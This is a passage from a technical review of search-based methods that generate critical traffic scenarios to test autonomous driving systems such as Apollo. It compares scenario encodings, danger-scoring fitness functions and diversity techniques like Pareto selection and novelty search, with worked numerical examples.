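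The encoding clearly lets the search cover more of the map. On the San Francisco map, scenoRITA's scenarios passed through all 91 junctions and 177 of the 201 signals. The drawback is that it finds few collisions, which make up only 62 of its 1,146 distinct violations on four maps. It averaged 5.4 collisions per run on Borregas Avenue, which has 60 lanes, and 1.2 on a Sunnyvale map with 3,061. Huai and colleagues suggest that on a large map many obstacles start far from the ego vehicle and need generations to come near it.

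None of the nine genes sets when a vehicle brakes or changes lane, so scenoRITA cannot target the overtake-and-brake sequence that AV-Fuzzer can easily represent.

### A mutation that cannot happen

Invalid scenarios arise in simple encodings too. In one example, a road has two lanes in the same direction, and every car is 4.5 metres long and drives at 15 m/s. The ego vehicle starts in the right lane at 0 m, and the chromosome describes two NPC vehicles. All positions refer to the centre of the car.

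| Vehicle | Start | Lane | Speed | After 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 m | right | 15 m/s | stay in lane |
| Y | 34 m | left | 15 m/s | stay in lane |

If a mutation changes Y's last gene to "move left", Y heads for a lane that does not exist. If it changes X's last gene to "move left" instead, the lane exists, but after four seconds X is at 90 m and Y is at 94 m, so the two cars overlap by half a metre once X is in the left lane.

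If the new scenario is invalid, the program can *reject* it and draw another. It can often do this from the script alone, without running a simulation. But the program has to reject more scenarios as traffic gets heavier. If each vehicle independently has an 80% chance of being valid, a scenario with two vehicles is valid 64% of the time, and one with twenty is valid about 1% of the time.

The search can also *repair* an invalid scenario. PAFOT does this during the run. If a gene sends a vehicle to a rectangle that is not next to its current one, or to a lane that doesn't exist, the program picks a neighbouring rectangle instead and writes the change back into the chromosome. In the example, slowing X to 13 m/s from the start would put it at 82 m after four seconds, with 7.5 metres between its bumper and Y's. This removes the overlap, but it also changes the threat to the ego vehicle, which,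 still at 15 m/s, would be 22 metres behind X instead of 30. Repairs can also turn many different invalid scenarios into the same few valid ones, which reduces variety.

The third option is to *penalise* the scenario by lowering its score. X could merge safely well ahead of Y or well behind it, but a series of small changes from one to the other passes through scenarios where they overlap. A penalised scenario may survive long enough for the search to get from one safe merge to the other. The size of the penalty is hard to choose. If a crash scores 10 and a good near miss scores 5, a penalty of 3 leaves a collision between X and Y with a score of 7, and the search will produce more of them. A penalty of 10 has almost the same effect as rejection. Zhang and colleagues assess how reasonably the road users behave as part of their evaluation, and report that this cut the share of invalid scenarios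 by at least 58% in two case studies.

### Physical limits on recorded traffic in AdvSim

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) uses continuous trajectories but starts from real traffic. It takes six-second scenes from recorded drives in North American cities and alters the path of a nearby vehicle. The search changes the vehicle's acceleration and steering at each time step, and can also shift its starting state. A standard bicycle model, which treats the car as having one steered wheel and one fixed wheel, turns these values into a path.

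Tight limits keep acceleration within ±2 m/s² and sideways acceleration within ±3 m/s². The path's curvature cannot exceed 0.2 per metre, so the turning radius must be at least 5 metres. At higher speeds the sideways limit requires a larger radius, because a car at speed *v* on a curve of radius *r* has a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 15 m/s the radius must be at least 225 / 3 = 75 metres.

AdvSim combines rejection with repair. It draws 200,000 random trajectories for the adversarial vehicle and discards any that leave the road, hit another road user or collide with the path that the human driver took in the recording. It then replaces each trajectory the search proposes with the nearest surviving one. The last condition is especially useful because it guarantees that the ego vehicle has at least one collision-free path.

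Moving a vehicle also changes what the ego vehicle's lidar would detect, so AdvSim edits the recorded sensor data to match. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) perturbs camera images, for example with blur or snow, rather than the manoeuvres of other vehicles.

Wang and colleagues compared five search methods on a driving system called P3. Bayesian optimisation fits a quick-to-evaluate model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next trial. The two gradient methods, NES and Bandit-TD, estimate from small changes which direction raises the score.

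| Search method | Trials per scene | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None (recorded traffic) | – | 8.5% |
| Bandit-TD | 100 | 14.6% |
| Random search | 100 | 14.7% |
| NES | 400 | 19.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 23.3% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 75 | 28.5% |

The genetic algorithm did worse than Bayesian optimisation despite having 21 times as many trials. It beat the other three methods, but this is less informative because it had 4 to 16 times as many trials as they did. The "random search" uses feedback: it takes a random step, keeps it if the score rises and otherwise steps the other way. The comparison therefore includes no search that samples trajectories without feedback.

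Elsewhere Wang and colleagues report a collision rate of 32.0% for Bayesian optimisation on P3, with the same values for all the other driving measures, so one of the two collision rates may be an error. Bayesian optimisation performs best with either figure. Wang and colleagues attribute its success to the small number of variables and to a score that changes too abruptly for gradient estimates. The method suits a single vehicle over a few seconds, but Zhang and colleagues note that standard Bayesian optimisation handles many variables poorly, which is why genetic algorithms attract interest for larger scenarios.

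AdvSim also shows that a wider encoding can lead to fewer failures being found. With Bayesian optimisation, perturbing two vehicles raised P3's collision rate slightly, from 32.0% to 33.5%, but perturbing five lowered it to 26.9%. Perturbing five vehicles can in principle produce any scene that perturbing one can, so the search probably failed to find dangerous scenes that were still available to it. Wang and colleagues suggest that plausible combinations become harder to find when several vehicles change at once.

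These collisions all come from open-loop tests. The driving system received one second of lidar data and produced a five-second plan, which the evaluation played out without revision. A car on the road would replan many times in five seconds, so the percentages measure how often plans were dangerous and probably overstate how often P3 would crash.

### Crossover between vehicles that affect each other

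When AV-Fuzzer or PAFOT swaps a vehicle between two scenarios, the vehicle keeps its manoeuvres but is separated from the vehicles that were around it. Suppose X brakes hard in front of the ego vehicle while Y drives alongside and blocks the other lane. If Y is moved to another scenario, the ego vehicle could change lane to avoid X, and Y would be ordinary traffic without X. Both new scenarios may therefore be safer than the original.

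DynNPC's crossover cuts the encoded scenario at one point and exchanges everything after it, so vehicles listed next to each other tend to stay together, whether or not they meet on the road. scenoRITA's crossover exchanges genes between two obstacles, which may both end up on new routes, and leaves the rest of the traffic unchanged.

A scripted manoeuvre can also be mistimed in a new scenario. Suppose Y is scripted to cut in just ahead of the ego vehicle at second eight. In its new scenario, another car has already slowed the ego vehicle from 15 to 10 m/s for four seconds, so the ego vehicle is 20 metres further back and Y cuts in harmlessly. PAFOT's encoding largely avoids this problem, because Y would head for the rectangle in front of the ego vehicle wherever that was.

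A scripted vehicle that ignores the ego vehicle can also cause crashes that most drivers would avoid, because it keeps going when the ego vehicle stops in front of it. Huai and colleagues examined a 12-hour AV-Fuzzer run in which 190 of 570 scenarios ended in a collision. In 69 of those collisions the NPC vehicle ran into the back of the ego vehicle, and in the other 121 it changed lane recklessly. In one case from their rerun of AutoFuzz, the ego vehicle stopped at a junction to give way and the other car drove straight into it. Zhang and colleagues note that recorded traffic has the same weakness.

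Reactive traffic solves this but can make the test too easy, since a careful NPC driver will also prevent collisions that the ego vehicle's mistakes would have caused. Lu and colleagues deal with this by giving each NPC vehicle one of three strategies. A yielding vehicle slows down to let the ego vehicle pass, an overtaking vehicle speeds up to get ahead of it, and an adversarial vehicle plans its speed to reach the shared stretch of road just when the ego vehicle would get there at its current speed.

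## Fitness functions that score danger

The fitness function determines which scenarios a search keeps from those the encoding lets it reach. Many fitness functions come from traffic engineering, where researchers study near misses to judge how safe a road is without waiting for crashes. The most widely used measure, time to collision, dates from 1972, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, warn that the older measures were designed to analyse human drivers and need care when applied to automated ones.

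### Five measures and their blind spots

In the table, *d* is the gap between the ego vehicle and the car ahead, and Δv is the speed at which that gap closes. A search usually scores a run by its most dangerous moment.

| Measure | Formula | Unit | More dangerous if | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | lowest *d* during the run | m | low | speed |
| Time to collision | d / Δv | s | low | close following at equal speeds |
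| Required deceleration | Δv² / (2d) | m/s² | high | close following at equal speeds |
| Time gap at a crossing point | t₂ − t₁ | s | low | how hard anyone had to brake |
| Impact speed | Δv at contact | m/s | high | every run without a crash |

Time to collision assumes that both vehicles keep their speed and direction. If one car follows another 5 m behind and both drive at 30 m/s, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. But if the front car braked hard, the rear car would still hit it. Time headway covers this case because it divides the gap by the rear car's speed, which gives 0.17 seconds here.

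Time to collision also works poorly at junctions. Suppose the paths of the ego vehicle and a van cross, and the ego vehicle will reach the crossing point in 3.0 seconds and the van in 3.4. A simple prediction that treats both as points never places them at the same spot at the same time, so the time to collision is again infinite. Westhofen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on this measure alone at urban junctions.

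The time gap at a crossing point, usually called *post-encroachment time*, is better suited to junctions. It runs from when the first road user leaves the shared patch of road to when the second enters it. The gap is undefined if the ego vehicle stops short and never enters. It also doesn't distinguish a smooth approach from an emergency stop that only just worked, since both can leave a gap of 0.4 seconds.

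Required deceleration is the constant braking that would bring the ego vehicle down to the other car's speed just as the gap disappears. The *brake threat number* compares this with what the brakes can do, allowing for how quickly the braking force can build up. If this number exceeds 1, braking can no longer prevent the crash. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) sets the limit for a pass at 0.8, and uses a time to collision of one second as an alternative criterion. *Utilizing Genetic Algorithms for Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Functions* (Kluck, Sumann and Wotawa, 2024) bases the fitness function of a genetic algorithm on the amount of emergency braking required.

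The standard definition of risk, cited in Zhang and colleagues' review of critical scenarios, combines the probability of harm with its severity. Of the five, only impact speed measures how severe a crash would be. But like a test oracle for collisions, it gives a search no guidance until a crash occurs.

### Where the measures disagree

Suppose that in each of three runs, the car ahead leaves the lane at the moment shown, so the danger does not increase after that.

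| Run | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 m | 10 m/s | 20 / 10 = 2 s | 10² / 40 = 2.5 m/s² |
| Q | 6 m | 1 m/s | 6 / 1 = 6 s | 1² / 12 = 0.08 m/s² |
| R | 40 m | 20 m/s | 40 / 20 = 2 s | 20² / 80 = 5 m/s² |

Minimum distance ranks Q as the most dangerous, although the ego vehicle would hardly need to brake. A search that used it would breed from Q and might end up with slow, dense traffic. Time to collision and required deceleration both rank P as more dangerous than Q. P and R have the same time to collision, but R needs twice the braking. Required deceleration equals Δv divided by twice the time to collision, so at the same time to collision, a car that is closing faster needs to brake harder. If the ego vehicle can brake at no more than 4 m/s², it can avoid a crash by braking in P but not in R.

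The choice of measure doesn't always matter this much. In *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023) ran about 400 simulations of a junction where the ego vehicle turns right and a partly hidden pedestrian crosses its path. Distance along the paths and a pessimistic version of time to collision identified the same strip of the search space, where the car and pedestrian arrive at almost the same time. The search varied only three parameters, one of which had almost no effect, so there was little scope for the two measures to give different results.

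### Four scores tested on the same driving model

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a more direct comparison in *AuthSim*. They trained an adversarial NPC vehicle four times on a three-lane motorway, changing only the score used as its reward. They used reinforcement learning instead of a genetic algorithm, but all four versions faced the same driving model.

The scores included time to collision, required deceleration and *time to brake*, which is the time left before the ego vehicle must start braking as hard as it can to avoid a collision. In run P, with braking limited to 4 m/s², the time to brake is 2 − 10 / (2 × 4) = 0.75 seconds.

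The fourth score, their own, divides the road in front of the ego vehicle into zones. If the NPC vehicle is in the *danger zone*, even instant full braking can't prevent a crash. Their formula for the length of this zone simplifies to Δv² / (2a), where Δv is the closing speed and *a* is the hardest possible braking. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it gives 12.5 m. The *boundary zone* extends to the distance at which the ego vehicle can still avoid the crash after a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, about 17 m at the same speed. The score adds up how much of each zone the NPC vehicle covers and for how long, with extra weight on the boundary zone, so it is highest for threats that the ego vehicle can just about handle.

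The table shows results from 1,000 test scenarios per score. The last two columns are averages for crashes that followed a lane change by the NPC vehicle.

| Score | Crashes | Ego vehicle hit the other car | Gap at cut-in | Cut-in to crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 290 | 222 | 4.63 m | 0.49 s |
| Time to brake | 256 | 162 | 5.57 m | 0.63 s |
| Required deceleration | 290 | 205 | 6.86 m | 0.59 s |
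| Zones | 287 | 270 | 7.22 m | 0.75 s |

The zone score produced no more crashes than time to collision or required deceleration, but in 94% of its crashes the ego vehicle ran into the other car, compared with 77% for time to collision. In samples of this size, chance would often produce a difference as large as that between 222 and 205, so the study gives no reason to prefer time to collision over required deceleration.

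The result for time to brake may be unreliable. Yang and colleagues print its formula with a plus sign, which is correct only if the braking rate is entered as a negative number. With a positive rate, run P would get 3.25 seconds instead of 0.75 and look much less urgent.

Yang and colleagues count a crash as valid whenever the ego vehicle hits the other car, which is a lenient criterion for all four scores. Even with the zone score, the crash came an average of only 0.75 seconds after the cut-in. After a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, full braking for the remaining 0.45 seconds would reduce the ego vehicle's speed by 1.8 m/s. Many of these "valid" crashes therefore probably could not have been avoided by braking.

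### Turning a traffic rule into a number

The five measures do not detect broken traffic rules, so a search for violations needs a score for how close the ego vehicle came to breaking a rule. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) derives this score from traffic rules written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens.

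Take the rule that speed must always stay below 80 km/h. The ego vehicle breaks it if its speed exceeds 80 at any moment, so the score is

ρ = max over t of (speed(t) − 80)

In an example by Sun and colleagues, a run that peaks at 85 km/h breaks the 80 km/h limit and scores +5. A run that peaks at 78 km/h scores −2, and one that peaks at 60 km/h scores −20. Both are lawful, but the scores let the search favour the 78 km/h run for breeding because it came closer to a violation.

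Longer rules combine these scores. "And" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" the larger, while "always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" the highest. Sun and colleagues' version of the Chinese yellow-light rule requires a car just short of the stop line to slow to below 0.5 km/h within three time steps. The car breaks the rule if its speed always stays at or above 0.5 km/h in that time, so the score is its lowest speed minus 0.5. Speeds of 9, 6, 3 and 0.2 km/h give a score of −0.3, which means the car only just obeyed. If the last speed is 1 km/h instead, the score is +0.5 and the rule is broken.

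LawBreaker also splits each law into the ways of breaking it and searches for each one separately. A car can break the yellow-light rule by rushing through when it had room to stop, or by hesitating on the stop line until the light turns red. With one score for the whole law, the search could keep returning the easier violation. In tests on Apollo 5.0 and 6.0, the tool found violations of 14 of 24 Chinese traffic laws.

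Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, score space instead. Their tool, SLaFE, uses a language model to convert the text of a law into conditions and a region that the ego vehicle must not enter while those conditions hold. The score is

|R_D ∩ R_T| / |R_D|

where R_D is the area the ego vehicle can currently reach and R_T is the forbidden region. Suppose the ego vehicle can reach 60 m² of road, of which 15 m² is a crossing with a pedestrian on it. The score is 15 / 60 = 0.25. If the search adds a van that blocks 30 m² of the permitted area, the score rises to 15 / 30 = 0.5. SLaFE's mutations do this deliberately, and they also move vehicles that block the way into the forbidden region. The drawback is that a score near 1 means the traffic has left the ego vehicle almost nowhere lawful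 to go.

Liu and colleagues compared seven tools on Apollo 7.0 using ten Chinese and American rules, giving each tool three hours of processor time. SLaFE triggered violations of all ten rules. VioHawk, an earlier tool that also steers the ego vehicle towards forbidden regions, triggered violations of nine, and no other tool did so for more than three. AV-Fuzzer found none, which is unsurprising because four of the rules concern parking in the wrong place and its score measures only whether the ego vehicle has room to stop. The tools also mutate scenarios differently, so the differences in results can't be attributed to the region score alone.

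### Templates for one traffic situation at a time

*Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2019) argues against inventing a new score for every test and offers templates that an engineer can fill in and combine. A badly designed fitness function leaves dangerous scenarios undiscovered, and the tester may then wrongly conclude that the software is safe. Testing a car that handles the whole driving task also requires many such functions, because the car meets many kinds of traffic situation.

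Their first template scores danger as

f = min over t of (d(t) − d_needed(t))

where d_needed is the safety distance at that moment, taken from any accepted model of safe driving. Lower values are more dangerous, as with the safety potential, which has the same form. They subtract the needed distance because a fixed limit would be wrong at most speeds. A 15 m gap in slow traffic that needs 8 m leaves 7 m to spare, while a 30 m gap at a speed that needs 45 m is 15 m too short. A search for the smallest gap would prefer the harmless one. The template also works as a test oracle, because a negative value means the ego vehicle violated its safety distance.

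The other templates make sure the intended situation occurs. In Hauer and colleagues' main example, the ego vehicle moves into the middle lane of a motorway behind car C2, while car C1 moves into the same lane behind the ego vehicle. Ten parameters set the other cars' starting positions, speeds and timing. Most combinations of values do not produce this situation, and the tester cannot script it because the driving system controls when the ego vehicle changes lane.

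Hauer and colleagues argue for searching for dangerous scenarios within a named situation, because engineers can interpret such results and certification authorities will ask for them. They also expect a single search over all possible scenarios to be too hard for current methods.

Each of these templates returns zero if its condition holds, and otherwise a measure of how far the run was from meeting it. The penalty varies because a constant one, though simpler, would leave the search choosing at random among the runs that failed the condition. For position, the penalty is a distance, so if the ego vehicle should be behind C2 but is 12 m ahead, the penalty is 12. (The general formula in the paper reverses this comparison and would penalise the correct position, but the worked example is right.) For timing, the penalty is the number of seconds from the middle of the permitted interval.

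The fitness function then nests the templates, with a large offset for each condition. The invented runs below use offsets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The search minimises the score.

| What happened | Score |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle never changed lane | ∞ |
| It changed lane 12 m ahead of C2 | 100,012 |
| It was behind C2, but C1 changed lane 5 m ahead of it | 10,005 |
| All positions were right, but the lane changes were 4 s apart | 1,004 |
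| Everything happened as intended, with 6 m to spare | 6 |
| Everything happened as intended, but the gap was 3 m too short | −3 |

The offsets ensure that a run with the right positions always scores better than one without them, however small the gaps in the second run. The search therefore first finds runs that produce the situation and then makes them more dangerous.

Hauer and colleagues could use these templates to write fitness functions for all 24 types of motorway crash and near-crash identified in a large study of everyday driving. This shows that the templates are flexible, but not that they find more faults than other scores. *Fitness Function Templates for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Kolb, Hauer and Pretschner, 2021) later adapted them to junctions. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues,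 2024) reports that the adapted functions guided the search effectively in a comparison with random testing.

### Flat stretches

A search gets no guidance where many scenarios have the same score. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) studied automated testing of 23 web services and found that these flat regions dominated, largely because of yes/no conditions in the code. Traffic rules contain many such conditions, such as whether a light is red or a junction is near, and they give the search no margin to improve.

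A score in coarse steps can cause the same problem. *CORTEX-AVD* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) awards up to four points for a small minimum distance, and every value below 820 gets all four. The paper reports its results in centimetres, with an average minimum distance of 181 cm in the random runs. If the steps are in centimetres too, most runs get all four points, and the score can't distinguish a pass at 8 m from one at 8 cm.

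Scoring only the worst moment, as AV-Fuzzer does, also hides progress. Suppose run A has safety margins of 4, 4, 4 and 4 m at four moments, and run B has 4, 100, 100 and 100 m. Both score 4, although A's margin is small throughout. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) examines an alternative that combines margins *x* and *y* as 1 / (1/x + 1/y). Applied to all four moments, it scores A at 1 and B at about 3.6, so A counts as closer to failure. But a run with margins of 2, 100, 100 and 100 m would score about 1.9 and count as safer than A, even though its smallest margin is 2 m and A's is 4 m.

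### Improvement in the wrong direction

A score can also be *deceptive*, meaning that improving it leads the search away from the failure. Suppose a driving system crashes when a car cuts in 30 m ahead, because the planner misjudges the other car's speed. At shorter distances, the emergency brake takes over and prevents a crash. A cut-in at 15 m leaves a minimum gap of 3 m, and one at 8 m leaves 1 m. A search that starts at 15 m and minimises this gap will move towards 8 m and away from the crash at 30 m, finding only closer near misses.

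One of Hauer and colleagues' templates has a milder version of this problem. It checks whether the ego vehicle is between two other cars and, if not, returns the distance to the midpoint between them. If the cars are at 0 and 100 m and the ego vehicle is at 105 m, it is only 5 m outside the gap but gets a penalty of 55. If the cars are at 0 and 20 m and the ego vehicle is at 50 m, it is 30 m outside but gets a penalty of only 40, so the search would rank the second run as better. Measuring the distance to the nearer car would fix this.

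A score that works well for one kind of failure can keep a search from finding another. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) tested a motion planner that could fail in two ways. The search concentrated on one area when it used a continuous measure, the ego vehicle's largest sideways displacement, and explored more widely when it used a yes/no signal for whether the planner had found a solution. One search got stuck in a local optimum and found only one of the two kinds of failure.

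### One term hiding another

Many tools add several measures into one score. The total in CORTEX-AVD runs from 0 to 22, with ten points for a crash and up to four each for minimum distance, distance at the highest closing speed, and time to collision at that moment. Shimanuki and colleagues point out that a total of 12 can be either a crash with two other points or a near miss with the maximum on the other three measures.

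Their results show how such a total can rise without many more crashes. In one junction scenario, the average score was 9.7 with random sampling and 13.3 with the genetic algorithm, the largest gain of the six scenarios, but crashes rose only from 651 to 673. Across all six scenarios, the extra crashes account for about a quarter of the rise in the average score.

Rule scores have a similar problem with units. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, discuss the rule that a car's speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment, the safety margin is

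max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20)

At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 60, the margin is max(1000, 40) = 1000. If the speed drops to 25, the car is much closer to meeting one of the violation's two conditions, but the margin is still 1000. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make the problem worse.

One possible remedy is to rescale every term to between 0 and 1. If the scale depends on the run, however, this can change which run counts as closer to failure, as *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) notes. A margin of 10 m on a scale of 100 m becomes 0.1, while a margin of 5 m on a scale of 20 m becomes 0.25, so the run with the larger margin looks more dangerous. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini avoid combining the terms. Their program works on one half of the rule at a time and learns from its progress which half to try more often. Pareto selection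 also keeps the terms separate.

### Hazards outside the formula

Some unsafe driving scores as safe on every measure of closeness. Yousefizadeh and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes sharply although the vehicle ahead is far away. The time to collision is long, but a car behind could hit the braking car. Their tool therefore simulates a scenario, changes something such as the weather, simulates it again, and scores how far the ego vehicle's response departs from what an expert would expect, such as slowing down in fog. This can expose faults without a near miss, but only where somebody has thought of the expectation.

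*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes fewer assumptions about what a fault looks like. Its fitness functions reward frequent and varied interactions between automated vehicles, and favour scenarios with as few of these vehicles as possible. A high score shows only that the vehicles affected one another, so the search depends on the test oracle to identify the dangerous interactions.

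## Searching for many kinds of crash instead of one

A search that scores scenarios only by how close they come to a crash does not reward finding different kinds of crash. Once one near miss outscores the rest of the population, the search keeps breeding from it and its descendants, so it finds more crashes of the same kind. This is called *premature convergence*, where the population becomes uniform before the search has covered much of the space.

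One kind of threat can take over a population within a few generations. Suppose a population contains four kinds in equal numbers, and scenarios where a car brakes hard score twice as high as the other three. With roulette selection, the braking scenarios' share of the parents rises from 25% to 2 / (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 40% after one round, then to 57%, 73% and 84% over the next three. Mutation slows the takeover, but most small changes to a braking scenario produce another braking scenario.

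In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues followed AV-Fuzzer through 100 consecutive steps of a search on Apollo 7.0. The collisions it found came in groups that had the same parents, and the groups were always of the same type.

### Pareto selection

One remedy is to make variety a second objective, separate from the danger score. The search must then rank scenarios on two scores at once. A scenario *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* consists of the scores of all candidates that no other candidate dominates. NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm that Huai and colleagues use for selection in scenoRITA, ranks scenarios by dominance.

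Take four invented scenarios. The search wants a small gap and a large difference from the rest of the population.

| Scenario | Smallest gap to another car | Difference from other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 m | 1 |
| B | 3 m | 6 |
| C | 6 m | 9 |
| D | 4 m | 3 |

B dominates D because it has a smaller gap and a larger difference. None of A, B and C dominates another, so they share rank 1 and D gets rank 2. In a larger population, NSGA-II sets the first front aside, finds the front of what remains, and so on. It then fills the next generation in order of rank, so if there is room for only three of these four, D drops out.

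Now suppose a mutation produces scenario E, with a gap of 2 m and a difference of 2. Nothing dominates E, so rank 1 has four scenarios for three places. NSGA-II breaks the tie by *crowding distance*, which favours scenarios with few neighbours. For each objective, it takes the distance between a scenario's two neighbours on the front and divides it by the front's full range. It then adds up the results:

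- E, between A and B: (3 − 1)/5 + (6 − 1)/8 = 1.03
- B, between E and C: (6 − 2)/5 + (9 − 2)/8 = 1.68

A and C are at the ends of the front and get an infinite value, so the search always keeps them. It drops E because E is too similar to A. A search based only on the gap would have kept A, E and B and dropped C, the most unusual scenario.

Crowding distance compares scores, so it can't distinguish two different crashes that score the same. This makes the choice of objectives important. scenoRITA has five: distance to an obstacle, speeding, slow lane changes, hard acceleration and hard braking. These spread the search over different kinds of violation, but a rear-end collision and a side collision both count as a distance of zero.

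More objectives also weaken the ranking. If the scores are independent, the chance that one of two random scenarios dominates the other falls from 1 in 2 with two objectives to 1 in 16 with five. Most of the population then ends up in the first few fronts, so much of the selection depends on crowding distance.

### Rewarding what is new

*Novelty search* rewards scenarios that differ from those the search has already tried. In their review of critical scenarios, Zhang and colleagues mention two early uses in driving tests. One adds a reward for dissimilar trajectories. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each difference relative to how much that quantity usually varies. If starting positions typically vary by 20 m and speeds by 1 m/s, a shift of 10 m counts as 0.5 and a change of 2 m/s counts as 2. AV-Fuzzer's random restart uses a similar idea, but only after the search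 has stalled.

The ego vehicle may not react to unusual traffic, so *BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) measures novelty in the ego vehicle's own behaviour. It samples the vehicle's motion ten times a second and summarises each one-second window with statistics such as the mean and variance of speed. A clustering algorithm then sorts these windows into ten groups of similar behaviour, which turns each run into a string of group numbers.

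The distance between two runs is the number of positions where the strings differ, plus the difference in length, divided by the length of the longer string. For example, the strings 1 1 2 2 3 and 1 1 2 4 4 3 3, shortened here to one number per second, differ at two of the five shared positions and by two in length, so their distance is (2 + 2)/7 = 0.57. The tool counts a behaviour as new if its distance from every earlier behaviour is above 0.4, and keeps the scenario for further mutation even if it was harmless. It also keeps any scenario that came closer to a violation than its parent.

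This measure is sensitive to timing. The strings 1 2 3 4 5 and 1 1 2 3 4 describe nearly the same drive, delayed by one second, but they differ at four of five positions and score 0.8. Cheng and colleagues compared the strings position by position so that the duration of a behaviour would count. Otherwise a car crawling behind a slow vehicle could look the same as one driving normally.

Many new behaviours bring the search no closer to a failure, so BehAVExplor also gives every stored scenario an *energy* that controls how often the search picks it. Energy rises when a scenario's offspring fail or come closer to failing, and drops slightly each time the search selects the scenario. The tool makes small changes to the NPC vehicles' speeds and positions when the energy is high, and gives some of the vehicles new routes when it is low.

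The table compares the full tool with random testing and with a version that lacks the reward for new behaviour. Each entry gives the number of violations, then the number of distinct kinds of violation, averaged over five 12-hour searches on Apollo 6.0. Violations include collisions, illegally crossing lines and failing to reach the destination.

| Ego vehicle's task | Random | Without behaviour reward | Full tool |
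|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a junction | 37.8 / 6.2 | 68.8 / 6.0 | 63.6 / 9.4 |
| Turn left | 34.4 / 4.8 | 87.8 / 4.6 | 78.0 / 8.0 |
| Follow a lane | 15.6 / 4.4 | 58.8 / 4.0 | 50.2 / 5.6 |
| Change lane | 38.6 / 4.8 | 66.0 / 3.4 | 51.6 / 5.6 |

(For the full tool's lane changes, Cheng and colleagues print a total of 61.6, but its parts add up to 51.6.)

This is the clearest example of premature convergence in these studies. Without the behaviour reward, the search found 1.7 to 3.8 times as many violations as random testing but slightly fewer kinds of violation in all four tasks. Adding the reward reduced the number of violations by 8% to 22% and increased the number of kinds by 40% to 74%.

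### Particles and causal graphs

Two newer methods build variety into the search in other ways. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Stein variational gradient descent, which moves a set of points, called particles, towards high values of a function while pushing them away from each other. Each particle is the starting position and heading of one road user relative to the ego vehicle. The function is a learned estimate of how dangerous that start is, and the tool updates it after every simulation. Without the push, the particles could all end up at the same dangerous start.

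The repulsion acts between road users in the same scenario, so it spreads the traffic around the ego vehicle but does little to make one scenario different from the next. A separate step varies the scenarios by drawing random candidates and picking the one furthest from its nearest earlier scenario.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on Apollo 8.0 in four CARLA towns, with 400 runs per town and four repeats. Between 18% and 30% of the runs ended in a violation, compared with 16% to 24% for their own version of MOSAT, the tool that mutates whole series of manoeuvres. Their MOSAT uses NSGA-II, but its danger objective only records whether a violation occurred and ignores near misses, which probably makes it a weaker baseline than it could be.

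Variety, measured as the average distance between the starting arrangements of failing scenarios, was 0.315 to 0.331 for the particle method and 0.281 to 0.302 for MOSAT. Replacing the selection step with random choice lowered the particle method's figure to between 0.292 and 0.301, so that step seems to account for most of the gain. The measure only describes where the vehicles started, so two scenarios that start far apart can still end in the same kind of crash.

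Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* that variety in the traffic, the ego vehicle's actions or the violations is not enough by itself, because the same action can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Their tool, Causal-Fuzzer, divides a circle of 50 m around the ego vehicle into 32 cells. At each moment it records which cells contain a car, what the ego vehicle is doing and whether a collision has occurred. From these records it estimates a *causal graph*, a diagram showing which recorded facts influence others. One graph in the paper links a collision to a car at the front right, a car at the rear right and an accelerating ego vehicle. The search favours scenarios whose graphs contain new combinations of links.

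The tool also uses the graph to choose which car to mutate. In one example, the estimated influence on the ego vehicle is 0.04 for an oncoming car and 0.73 for a car in the next lane. The tool therefore mutates the oncoming car with probability 0.04/0.77, or 5%, and the other car with probability 95%. Half the time it mutates at random instead, so that it doesn't depend entirely on the estimates.

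On Apollo 7.0, Causal-Fuzzer found an average of 98.4 violations in ten hours, compared with 42.4 for DoppelTest, a tool that puts several copies of Apollo in one scenario, and 36.4 for AV-Fuzzer. The paper's abstract presents these totals as a measure of diversity, but they include repeats. Causal-Fuzzer found 12.9 distinct combinations leading to a violation, compared with 6.8 for AV-Fuzzer and 5.5 for DoppelTest. Tang and colleagues report a 134% improvement over DoppelTest, but the improvement over AV-Fuzzer, the best rival on this measure, is about 90%.

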